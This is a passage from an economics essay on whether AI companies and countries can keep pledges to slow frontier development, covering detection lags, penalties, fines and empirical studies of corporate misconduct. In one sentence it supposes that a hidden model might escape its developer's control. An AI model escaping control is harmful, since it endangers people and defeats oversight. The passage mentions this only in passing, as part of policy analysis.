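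Suppose both companies have been pacing and one starts to race at time 0. Its rival sees nothing unusual until time L, when the first of the faster models comes out, and then starts racing too. By then the cheater is (1−g)L ahead. Neither company can go faster than 1, so the lead is permanent. The prospect of a race after discovery discourages cheating, but a longer lag gives the cheater a bigger lead in that race.

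In the lowest region, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and in the highest any lag will do. In between, pacing can last only if L is at most a critical value L*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. For a constant hazard and the values above, pacing is worth 0.4 and cheating is worth

B(L) = 1/(1.5+λ) − e^(−(1.5+λ)L) × [1/(1.5+λ) − 1/(2+λ)]

This equals 1/(2+λ), the value of an ordinary race, if the rival notices immediately, and 1/(1.5+λ) if the rival never notices. The table's figures are calculated from the paper's formula; Fudenberg and Koh did not publish them.

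| Hazard λ | Cheating, if the rival notices at once | Cheating, if the rival never notices | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | any |

At a hazard of 0.7, restraint holds only if the detection lag is below about 0.20 time units. At 0.9, it holds up to about 0.61. Restraint can withstand slower detection when the technology is more dangerous because pacing carries no risk and is worth 0.4 at every hazard, while a cheater is exposed to the danger it creates. The higher the hazard, the sooner a disaster is likely to end the profits from the cheater's lead, and the larger that lead must be to make cheating worthwhile. At the critical lag, the lead raises the cheater's profits in the ensuing race by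 about 10 per cent when the hazard is 0.7 and by 36 per cent when it is 0.9.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because these time units don't convert sensibly into months. With r = 3, a company that discounts at 10 per cent a year would have a time unit of 30 years, and profits in a race between level companies would grow by about 3 per cent a year. AI companies expect far faster growth. The growth rate can't simply be raised, because the model requires companies' discount rate to be higher than the rate at which their profits grow when both race.

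Another simplification is that hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody until the company deploys them, and that they don't speed up research. If a company used them to build their successors, it could pull further ahead during the lag, so L* would presumably be shorter. But a hidden model that could escape control would endanger the cheater sooner, which might deter cheating.

A bigger worry is whether the companies would carry out the threatened punishment of racing forever. In the middle region the threat is formally credible, because racing is each company's best reply to a rival that races. But if a breach were discovered almost at once, both companies would earn more by returning to pacing than by racing forever, so a company that expected its rival to forgive a brief breach would have less to fear. After a longer breach, capability may already be too far above the threshold for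 a return to pacing to be worthwhile. Prompt detection does not guarantee restraint either, because both companies racing is an equilibrium at every detection lag. Shortening the lag, for instance with the embedded evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh mention, makes it possible to keep a pledge, but the companies must still expect each other to keep it.

### Not knowing whether a rival has stopped

A company may also be unsure whether its rival has slowed down at all. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies choose when to stop development permanently, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Each learns only after a random lag that the other has stopped. The company that stops first gives up growth, keeps losing customers to its rival, and remains exposed to the danger until the rival learns that it has stopped.

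If news is slow enough, both companies may race until disaster, although neither would if it could see the other clearly. In one numerical example with a hazard of 1, this can happen when the average lag exceeds 15 time units. Doubling the hazard in the same formula raises that threshold to 35, so here too, the more dangerous the technology, the slower news can be before this outcome becomes possible. With faster news, the companies eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a war of attrition, which pushes capability past the point where both would have stopped under perfect observation.

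Faster news can even do harm when companies distrust each other. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops. They might agree to stop on the same date, but each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and fast news shortens that wait. In the paper's example, a company that gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational can still join a simultaneous stop if news takes more than about 2.3 time units on average. If news takes less than about 0.56 time units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between those two values, neither arrangement works and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

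The temptation to wait is realistic, although that level of distrust is extreme and the problem disappears at high trust. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, which include each lab verifying that the others have "actually stopped", and says labs have not paused so far because they lack confidence that others would follow. If every company waited to see the others stop first, none would stop. A common start date, with inspectors already in place, avoids some of this difficulty.

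### Growing compute and the time left to respond

Detection helps only if there is still time to act on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how that time changes during a pause. The paper models two countries, a leader and a follower, and its numbers don't describe companies.

Both countries halt capability research but keep adding chips, so compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. If it starts after 12 months of compliance, it needs 8.61 months, and after 24 months it needs only 5.74. The time shrinks because the stock of chips that a cheater could turn to forbidden work grows, even though the visible gap in capability stays the same.

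Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if both race openly. Inspectors uncover cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they uncover it within the w months available for a response is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts development and both get 1.0.

A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the cheater's expected payoff to 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the payoff from complying. Inspection must therefore be frequent enough that m is at least 0.383/w. But inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each than an open race, so neither will accept an m above 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window, w, is at least 6.89 months. The follower's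 window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the inspection needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
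| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

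Greater danger doesn't always help sustain the agreement in Gan's model, unlike in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the full scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made a race more survivable, so the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The threat matters because a successful cheat wins strategic control, which accounts for four fifths of what each country could gain, so cheating stays tempting even when it is very dangerous. With a lower risk of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

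A government can fine companies or shut them down, so a limit on companies need not rest on the threat of a renewed race. The shrinking window probably applies to companies too. If they may keep buying chips under a limit, a forbidden training run of a given size takes less time every month, and an inspection schedule that was adequate in the first year may be too slow in the second. Rival companies may also be more evenly matched than Gan's two countries. A cheat among equals has no gap to close, so an agreement can start only if a cheat needs a long lead for a decisive advantage. Cooperation is supportable through month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, but is never supportable if a six-month lead is enough.

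### Two answers on voluntary pledges

Gan's racing model implies that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that one can. Most of the disagreement comes from what companies can do after a breach. In Gan's model they never respond, so a cheater keeps its whole head start without further consequences. Fudenberg and Koh let companies monitor each other and respond, so a cheater must weigh its head start against the race it will start.

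Their case of a rival that never notices is close to Gan's assumption, and it leads to the same result over much of the range. At a hazard of 0.7, unnoticed cheating is worth 0.455 and pacing 0.4, so the pledge fails. Gan's paper on countries supports the same explanation. There, Gan keeps the account of how AI progresses and becomes dangerous, adds detection and a response, and finds that an agreement can hold for a time.

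The models also differ in that Gan's race ends, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies compete indefinitely and always have future profits to lose. In Gan's model, at full speed, the second half of the capability gain comes in about the last three months, and then one company wins the prize. A company that cheats near the end may have won before its rivals can respond. If AI development is heading for a short, decisive period, Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result becomes less relevant as that period approaches.

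Which model fits better may also depend on what a company has promised. Rivals can see within days that a company has released a model it promised to hold back, so a pledge about releases resembles the case with a short lag. A pledge about internal deployment, such as waiting two weeks before using a new model for the company's own research, is closer to Gan's case because rivals can't see whether the company kept it.

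Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hopeful result is that rivals slow down when one company does. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that this depends on a commitment that rivals find credible. The result concerns the effects of a kept promise and doesn't address what would make a company keep it.

Neither Gan's racing model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes a regulator, a fine or a false alarm. The companies in both models also agree on how dangerous AI is, and in Fudenberg and Koh's they can see exactly where the safety threshold lies, but real companies disagree about the danger and the threshold. A rival's sudden improvement might come from cheating or from a better algorithm, and a company that mistook honest progress for a breach could start the race that the threat of retaliation was meant to prevent.

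Each company in these models also acts as a single person who wants the highest long-run profit. Real companies act through managers, who may be paid for this year's results or expect to leave before anyone discovers a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If the manager discounts the future twice as heavily as in the example above, with r = 6 instead of 3, the longest lag at which restraint survives falls from about 0.20 time units to 0.09 at a hazard of 0.7. Detection quick enough to deter the company's owners could therefore still fail to deter its manager.

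## What a breach would earn a company and what it would cost

Whether the threat of government punishment deters a company from a breach depends on what the company would gain, how likely the government is to catch it, and what it would lose if caught.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a breach brings a company a gain G and, with probability p, a penalty F. A company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will breach when

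G > p × F

So a penalty deters a breach only if it is larger than G/p, the gain from the breach divided by the probability of being caught. On this reasoning, a government that can afford few inspections could compensate with heavier fines.

In Gan's racing model, a secret one-month lead among three otherwise evenly matched companies raises a company's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 per cent. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, that increase is worth about $17 billion. To deter a company that puts its chance of punishment at 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed about $34 billion.

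An estimate of $1 trillion for the prize may be too low. The offer price in Anthropic's November IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). If its two rivals were worth the same, and the prize were half of the three companies' combined value, as in Gan's baseline, the prize would be $2.25 trillion. A lead also brings profits forward. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, getting all future profits a month sooner adds about $12 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company.

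| Assumptions | Gain from the breach | Penalty needed at a 50% chance of punishment | Penalty needed at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion prize, one-month lead | $17bn | $34bn | $169bn |
| Same, but a lead matters half as much | $8bn | $17bn | $84bn |
| Same, but profits also arrive a month sooner | $29bn | $59bn | $294bn |
| $2.25 trillion prize, one-month lead | $38bn | $76bn | $380bn |
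| $1 trillion prize, six-month lead | $106bn | $212bn | $1,062bn |

The length of the lead and the chance of punishment matter most. Delay also weakens a penalty. At the same discount rate, a fine paid five years after the breach would have to be $54 billion to deter as well as a $34 billion fine paid immediately.

The least certain assumption is that there is a lasting prize. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be fleeting. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) observed that Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI by the third quarter. If companies keep losing their leads like this, a month's advantage is worth much less than $17 billion. It would be worth more if self-improving AI made one lead permanent.

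### What the accounts show about the cost of delay

A company with Anthropic's finances doesn't need to break a limit to get through the next year. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the same period and puts cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. The official accounts show a loss of $80 billion, but most of that came from revaluing convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, as the company's value rose. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

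Its longer-term obligations are much larger. Tully adds up $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the chips. That is more than twice its cash after the share sale. Other totals run from $750 billion to about $800 billion, probably because they count different contracts. Customers, however, can mostly cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It also warned that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others and cut off its access to infrastructure (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

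The company owes these payments whether it complies or cheats, so they don't by themselves make a breach profitable. But because the company has already paid for the chips, a forbidden training run is cheap and leaving the chips idle is expensive. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year, or about $1.6 billion a month. If a limit stopped all of that research and the chips had no other use, the company would lose roughly that much each month.

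If a limit covered only training, a company could probably use the freed chips to serve customers, at least at first. Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating how much compute it would need, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says capacity could limit sales. The fixed payments would hurt most if customers left for a better model, which could happen if a rival cheated or if the limit didn't bind foreign companies.

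Growth expectations are a more immediate source of pressure. At the offer price, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to keep rising fast. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz called this "not good growth" and noted that prediction markets cut their estimate of the company's value by about 4 per cent, even though people already knew that its models had lost ground. On a value of $1.5 trillion, 4 per cent is $60 billion. Managers who fear another such quarter may care more about avoiding it than about slightly improving their chance of a distant prize.

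The other leading companies depend on investors too. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Google announced plans the same month to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over the next five years. The largest cloud companies are borrowing to fund this spending, and they will owe interest on schedule even if governments agree to slow research. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that these companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds this year.

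### How investors responded to talk of slowing down

Anthropic told investors in October that it would not slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It would accept embedded evaluators, but the rest of Amodei's September plan had to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also takes the core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore restrict what the company has told its shareholders it depends on. Five weeks after the prospectus, Amodei still announced the 14-day wait, which binds only Anthropic, but the prospectus had not ruled out small sacrifices.

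Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so no share price showed how investors first reacted to the calls to slow down. Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would postpone its initial public offering (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also said the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Parekh wrote in October that observers now expected the offering in 2027. The delay shows that a company can postpone a share sale and cite safety as the reason. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety, because the company had raised a very large sum six months earlier.

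Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) took this as a sign of the company's priorities. He accepted that Amodei's worry was genuine but wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Buyers didn't seem put off by the call for a slowdown or by more than 90 pages of risk warnings. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the offer price was $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and that the shares closed 17 per cent above that price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows.

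This is weak evidence that investors tolerate restraint. They may have assumed that no slowdown would happen, or that any slowdown would also bind Anthropic's rivals and so protect its position. The price also fell short of the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion valuation that Tully had reported as the expectation in October, and nobody can say how much of the gap was due to the wider market.

Shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic's managers, because the founders hold a special class of share that largely keeps them in control. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. Investors can still sell their shares, which can lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money and pay staff in shares. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that pressure for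 profit after the listing would test the company's founding commitment.

### Fines under current law

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Penalties would reach the $34 billion in the example only after 34,000 violations at the maximum fine.

The EU AI Act is much tougher. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is more. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion if the last quarter only matches the third, so its maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion. Even a certain fine of that size would not cancel a gain of $17 billion. A company would need revenue of more than $1.1 trillion for the maximum fine to reach $34 billion. Because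 the ceiling depends on revenue from all of a company's products, Alphabet, Google's parent, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, could face a fine of around $12 billion for the same conduct.

A government that adopted a hard limit could set higher fines than these. Fines as large as today's would barely deter a company that believed the prize was as big as assumed here.

Raising fines helps only up to a point. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own. Likewise, no fine can cost a company's owners more than the company's worth, W, so fines can deter a breach that would gain the company G only if the chance of punishment is at least G/W. For a $1.5 trillion company and a gain of $17 billion, that is only about 1 per cent.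 For the same gain, a newcomer worth $10 billion would not be deterred even if it were certain to be fined everything it owned.

Anthropic could pay a $34 billion fine out of its cash. The much larger fines needed when detection is unlikely would be harder to collect, because most of the company's value lies in future profits that may disappear once it loses customers or permission to train. The limit on what a company can pay matters most for a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. Liability for the damage therefore can't deter companies in proportion to the danger, which is a good reason to punish the breach itself before any harm occurs.

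### Losing customers, chips or time

Barring a company from selling would cost it far more than any existing fine. A six-month ban would cost Anthropic $34 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Much of that would be a direct loss of cash, because Anthropic's contracts would still require most of its payments for compute. Such contracts already make delay expensive, and they would also make a sales ban a stronger deterrent. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

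The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a whole company. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and they were still suspended when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared later that month. Anthropic's revenue nonetheless grew by 45 per cent in the next quarter, so suspending only a company's newest models may do less financial harm than expected.

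In February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a national security risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government's actions were lawful. The episode shows that a company can lose access to a market for reasons unrelated to any limit on AI. This weakens deterrence, because a company that expects to be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

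Cutting off chips or cloud services would stop both research and sales. Anthropic is exposed because it rents most of its capacity, with $389.9 billion pledged to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft alone. Those suppliers would be reluctant to act on their own because they would lose a huge customer, and Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. A government would probably have to order the cut-off. Google and SpaceX run their own data centres, so a government could stop deliveries of new chips to them but would have to enter the buildings to switch off the chips they already have.

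The heaviest sanctions may be the least believable. If a government cut off a company that owed its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, the suppliers would lose revenue they are counting on to repay their own bonds, which pension funds and banks hold. Reuters reports that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread. Officials might well settle for a milder sanction, and a company that foresaw this would discount the threat, so in Becker's terms a larger penalty (F) can lower the probability that it is imposed (p).

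A regulator could avoid some of these problems by temporarily halting the offender's capability research while letting it go on selling its existing models. In the example, a company that gained a month and then had to stop for two would end up a month behind its rivals. Its chance of the prize would fall to 31.7 per cent, a loss of about $16 billion compared with never having cheated. A halt of slightly more than two months is therefore enough to deter a breach if the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, but it has to last about a year if the chance is 10 per cent.

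The length of the research halt needed to deter a breach doesn't depend on the size of the prize, because a larger prize raises the gain from cheating and the loss from falling behind by the same proportion. So a regulator wouldn't need to know whether the prize was worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion, as it would to set a fine. The company would also keep the income it needs to pay its creditors. But the halt has to begin before the race is decided, and the regulator must be able to check that research has stopped. The threat of a halt also wouldn't deter a company that no longer has a chance of winning.

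### The case that investors punish recklessness

Investors could make some of these penalties unnecessary if they expected a reckless company to lose business. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and they could leave quickly after a scandal. When Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos in April because it considered release too risky, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion, and in May they valued it at $965 billion. Holding back the model clearly didn't drive them away, though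 rapid revenue growth probably explains most of the rise.

Going public also makes a breach more expensive to hide. Securities law forbids a listed company to mislead investors about anything important to its share value, and shareholders can sue if the price falls when the truth comes out. If investors expected a discovered breach to cut Anthropic's market value by 10 per cent, its owners could lose about $150 billion. In the one-month example, that potential loss would deter a breach even if the chance of discovery were only about 11 per cent.

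However, investors can react only to what they learn. If they saw anything of a forbidden run on internal systems, it would be an unexpectedly good product, which they would probably reward. Even a publicly known accident may not hurt the responsible company much more than its rivals. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Each company therefore bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

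Altman has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The market can discipline a company even if its shareholders don't share that view, but only if they expect a breach to cost it money. If the penalty for a proven breach were a $1 million fine and the company kept its lead, the share price might even rise on the news. A credible threat to halt the company's research or shut it out of its markets would give investors a reason to sell as soon as they suspected a breach.

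## Experiments and statistical studies of rule-breaking under pressure

The calculations so far assume that a company weighs what it would gain from a breach against what it would lose. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on real firms and laboratory volunteers. They mostly find that people break more rules under pressure, but the increase is usually modest, and in some settings competition improves conduct.

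### When customers want the rule broken

New York State requires emissions tests at private garages and fixes the price, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, using 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

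Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times as much effect. The table breaks the result down, and some of its figures are sums of the study's coefficients.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra nearby competitor (percentage points) |
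|---|---|
| All tests | 0.09 |
| Cars built 1996–2000, easier to pass fraudulently | 0.25 |
| Cars built from 2001, harder to pass fraudulently | about 0 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | no clear effect |

The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, and garages don't choose their locations at random, so there could be an innocent explanation. But it would have to account for two findings. Competition affected pass rates only for cars built before 2001, where the rules left mechanics more room to cheat by wiping fault codes just before the test. And garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby.

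The result for newer cars is encouraging for designing limits on AI, because a test that was harder to manipulate removed the effect of competition even though garages still competed. The result for new garages is less encouraging. About three quarters of them closed within two years, so they had little to lose. The state did enforce its rules, but in 2010 it revoked or suspended the licences of only about 1.5 per cent of garages.

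Other evidence suggests that competition improves conduct. In *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Chen, Tian, Xu and Zhang report that firms facing greater threats from rivals' products committed less misconduct. Misconduct also fell in industries that large tariff cuts had suddenly exposed to foreign competition. Tariff cuts change much else about an industry, including which firms survive, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. The economists also found that misconduct was followed by weaker sales performance, but only at firms with strong competitors, presumably because their customers could switch to a rival.

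The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether customers benefit from the violation. A driver wants the fraudulent pass, whereas most customers gain nothing when a supplier injures its workers or falsifies its accounts. AI companies are more like the garages in this respect, because breaching a limit would give customers a better model, and they would have no way of knowing how the company had made it.

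The car industry allows a comparison with fewer and larger firms. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that combined data on cars' actual emissions, prices and the strictness of standards with two measures of competition: the maker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. The estimate depends on a statistical model of a small group of manufacturers, so one company's behavior could heavily influence it.

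### Earnings targets, debts and booms

Investors can punish a company for narrowly missing analysts' earnings forecasts. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined how the pressure to meet those forecasts affects workers. It compared firms that met forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, with firms that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers in the first group are the most likely to have strained to reach the target. The data covered 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

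The firms that only just met forecasts had injury rates roughly 12 per cent higher. Injuries rose with output per employee and with cuts in discretionary spending, which suggests that employees worked faster and managers spent less on training and supervision. The main weakness is that the pressure was not randomly assigned, so firms that narrowly met forecasts may differ from the others in other ways. Some firms that missed forecasts had probably strained just as hard, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

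Later researchers made the same comparison for wage theft, which, unlike an injury, is always a violation. UCLA Anderson Review reports that firms that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14 per cent more likely to commit it, for example by denying overtime pay. It also describes research that found better safety records in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market, whereas Anthropic has just moved toward being publicly traded.

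Caskey and Ozel explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) that strong unions, insurance costs that rose with injuries, and large government contracts weakened the link between earnings targets and injuries. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records, which gives managers under pressure a reason to keep safety in mind. A government that buys a lot of AI could use its contracts in the same way.

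A shortage of money seems to have a similar effect to earnings targets. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 2,251 American firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, a typical variation in their sample, its injury rate the next year rose by 5.6 per cent of the average. They warn that this isn't strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since something else might raise both.

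Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed some firms' cash and not others': a tax holiday on foreign profits, the 2008 credit squeeze, and swings in oil prices that raised or lowered the cash available to oil producers' non-oil businesses. In all three, injury rates fell when cash flow rose, by 8 to 12 per cent for a typical increase. However, the oil comparison relied on only 19 firms, and an earlier, smaller study had found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that firms short of cash may cut safety in ways that inspectors don't penalise.

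Pressure from lenders may make companies less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more injuries after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs. The finding is relevant to a company like Anthropic, which has warned that missing one obligation could put it in default on others.

But firms with plenty of money also break rules. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. When mines received more cash but the value of their output didn't increase, injuries fell. The results differ because each hour spent on safety costs more in lost production when prices are high.

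Leading AI companies look more like mines in a boom than indebted manufacturers. Anthropic has ample cash, and leaving its research chips idle would be expensive. A cash crisis would be dangerous, but this evidence suggests that a company might also break a limit while it is rich, because stopping is most expensive when business is good.

### Executive pay and falling behind

Managers may gain from misconduct that harms their own firm. *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance* (Harris and Bromiley, 2005) compared 435 American companies that corrected their accounts between 1997 and 2002 because of irregularities, each with a company of similar size in the same industry. The estimated chance of a later correction stayed low until stock options, which pay off only if the share price rises above a set level, passed about 76 per cent of the chief executive's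 pay. It then rose rapidly, to 21 per cent over five years at the companies that relied on options most. Bonuses, which were much smaller, had no detectable effect.

Performance mattered even more. For the worst performers relative to their industry, the estimated chance was 45 per cent. Companies that had just had an exceptional year were also at higher risk, perhaps because investors expected them to repeat it. The final version of the paper, *Incentives to Cheat*, again points to pay and poor relative performance. But the measure is loose, because only about one in ten of the corrections involved fraud or illegal practices, according to INFORMS, which published the paper.

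The result on pay is disputed. *CEO Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Larcker, 2009) describes a study that matched chief executives on many more characteristics and found that those with stronger equity incentives had slightly fewer irregularities. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Larcker and others later found more misreporting where a manager's wealth rose with the firm's riskiness. This may explain part of the disagreement. A manager who owns shares loses money when a scandal breaks, but an option's value can't fall below zero, so a manager who holds options has more reason to gamble.

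A more recent study by Bouwmeester and Matthaei, *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, covers regulatory breaches in general, using data on 684 American companies over about 25 years. When the equity share of executives' pay rose by a fifth, for instance from 40 to 48 per cent, the company received 16.5 per cent more fines. The sample included only companies fined at least once, so the result concerns how often such companies break rules and is little evidence of what leads a company to its first breach. Most of the fines also went to subsidiaries, while the study measured the pay of executives at the parent companies.

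Competition inside a company can have similar effects. Haß, Müller and Vergauwe found in *Tournament incentives and corporate fraud* (2015) that fraud was more common at companies where the chief executive earned far more than the managers below, a pay gap that makes promotion more valuable.

### How much goes undetected

Most of this research counts only discovered misconduct, so a factor that makes firms easier to catch can look like one that makes them cheat. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001 to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

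Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. When it collapsed, its former clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers examined them closely for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the collapse and came to light after it. Suppose that such frauds were exposed at 1 per cent of other companies and 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny would have caught at most a third of it, since even the extra scrutiny will have missed some.

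"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that one third of corporate frauds normally come to light, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. It divides the known frauds by that share and concludes that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimate relies on comparing Arthur Andersen's former clients with other companies. It fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, although earlier studies had found them no worse than other auditors' clients. The frauds are also only alleged, because companies settled the cases before any court ruled on intent.

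In the earlier example, a secret one-month lead was worth $17 billion. If the company had a one-in-three chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed about $51 billion to deter it. Nobody knows whether a forbidden training run would be easier to find than false accounts. The run would use many chips and a lot of electricity, which could reveal it, but false accounts appear in a public document that outsiders can check.

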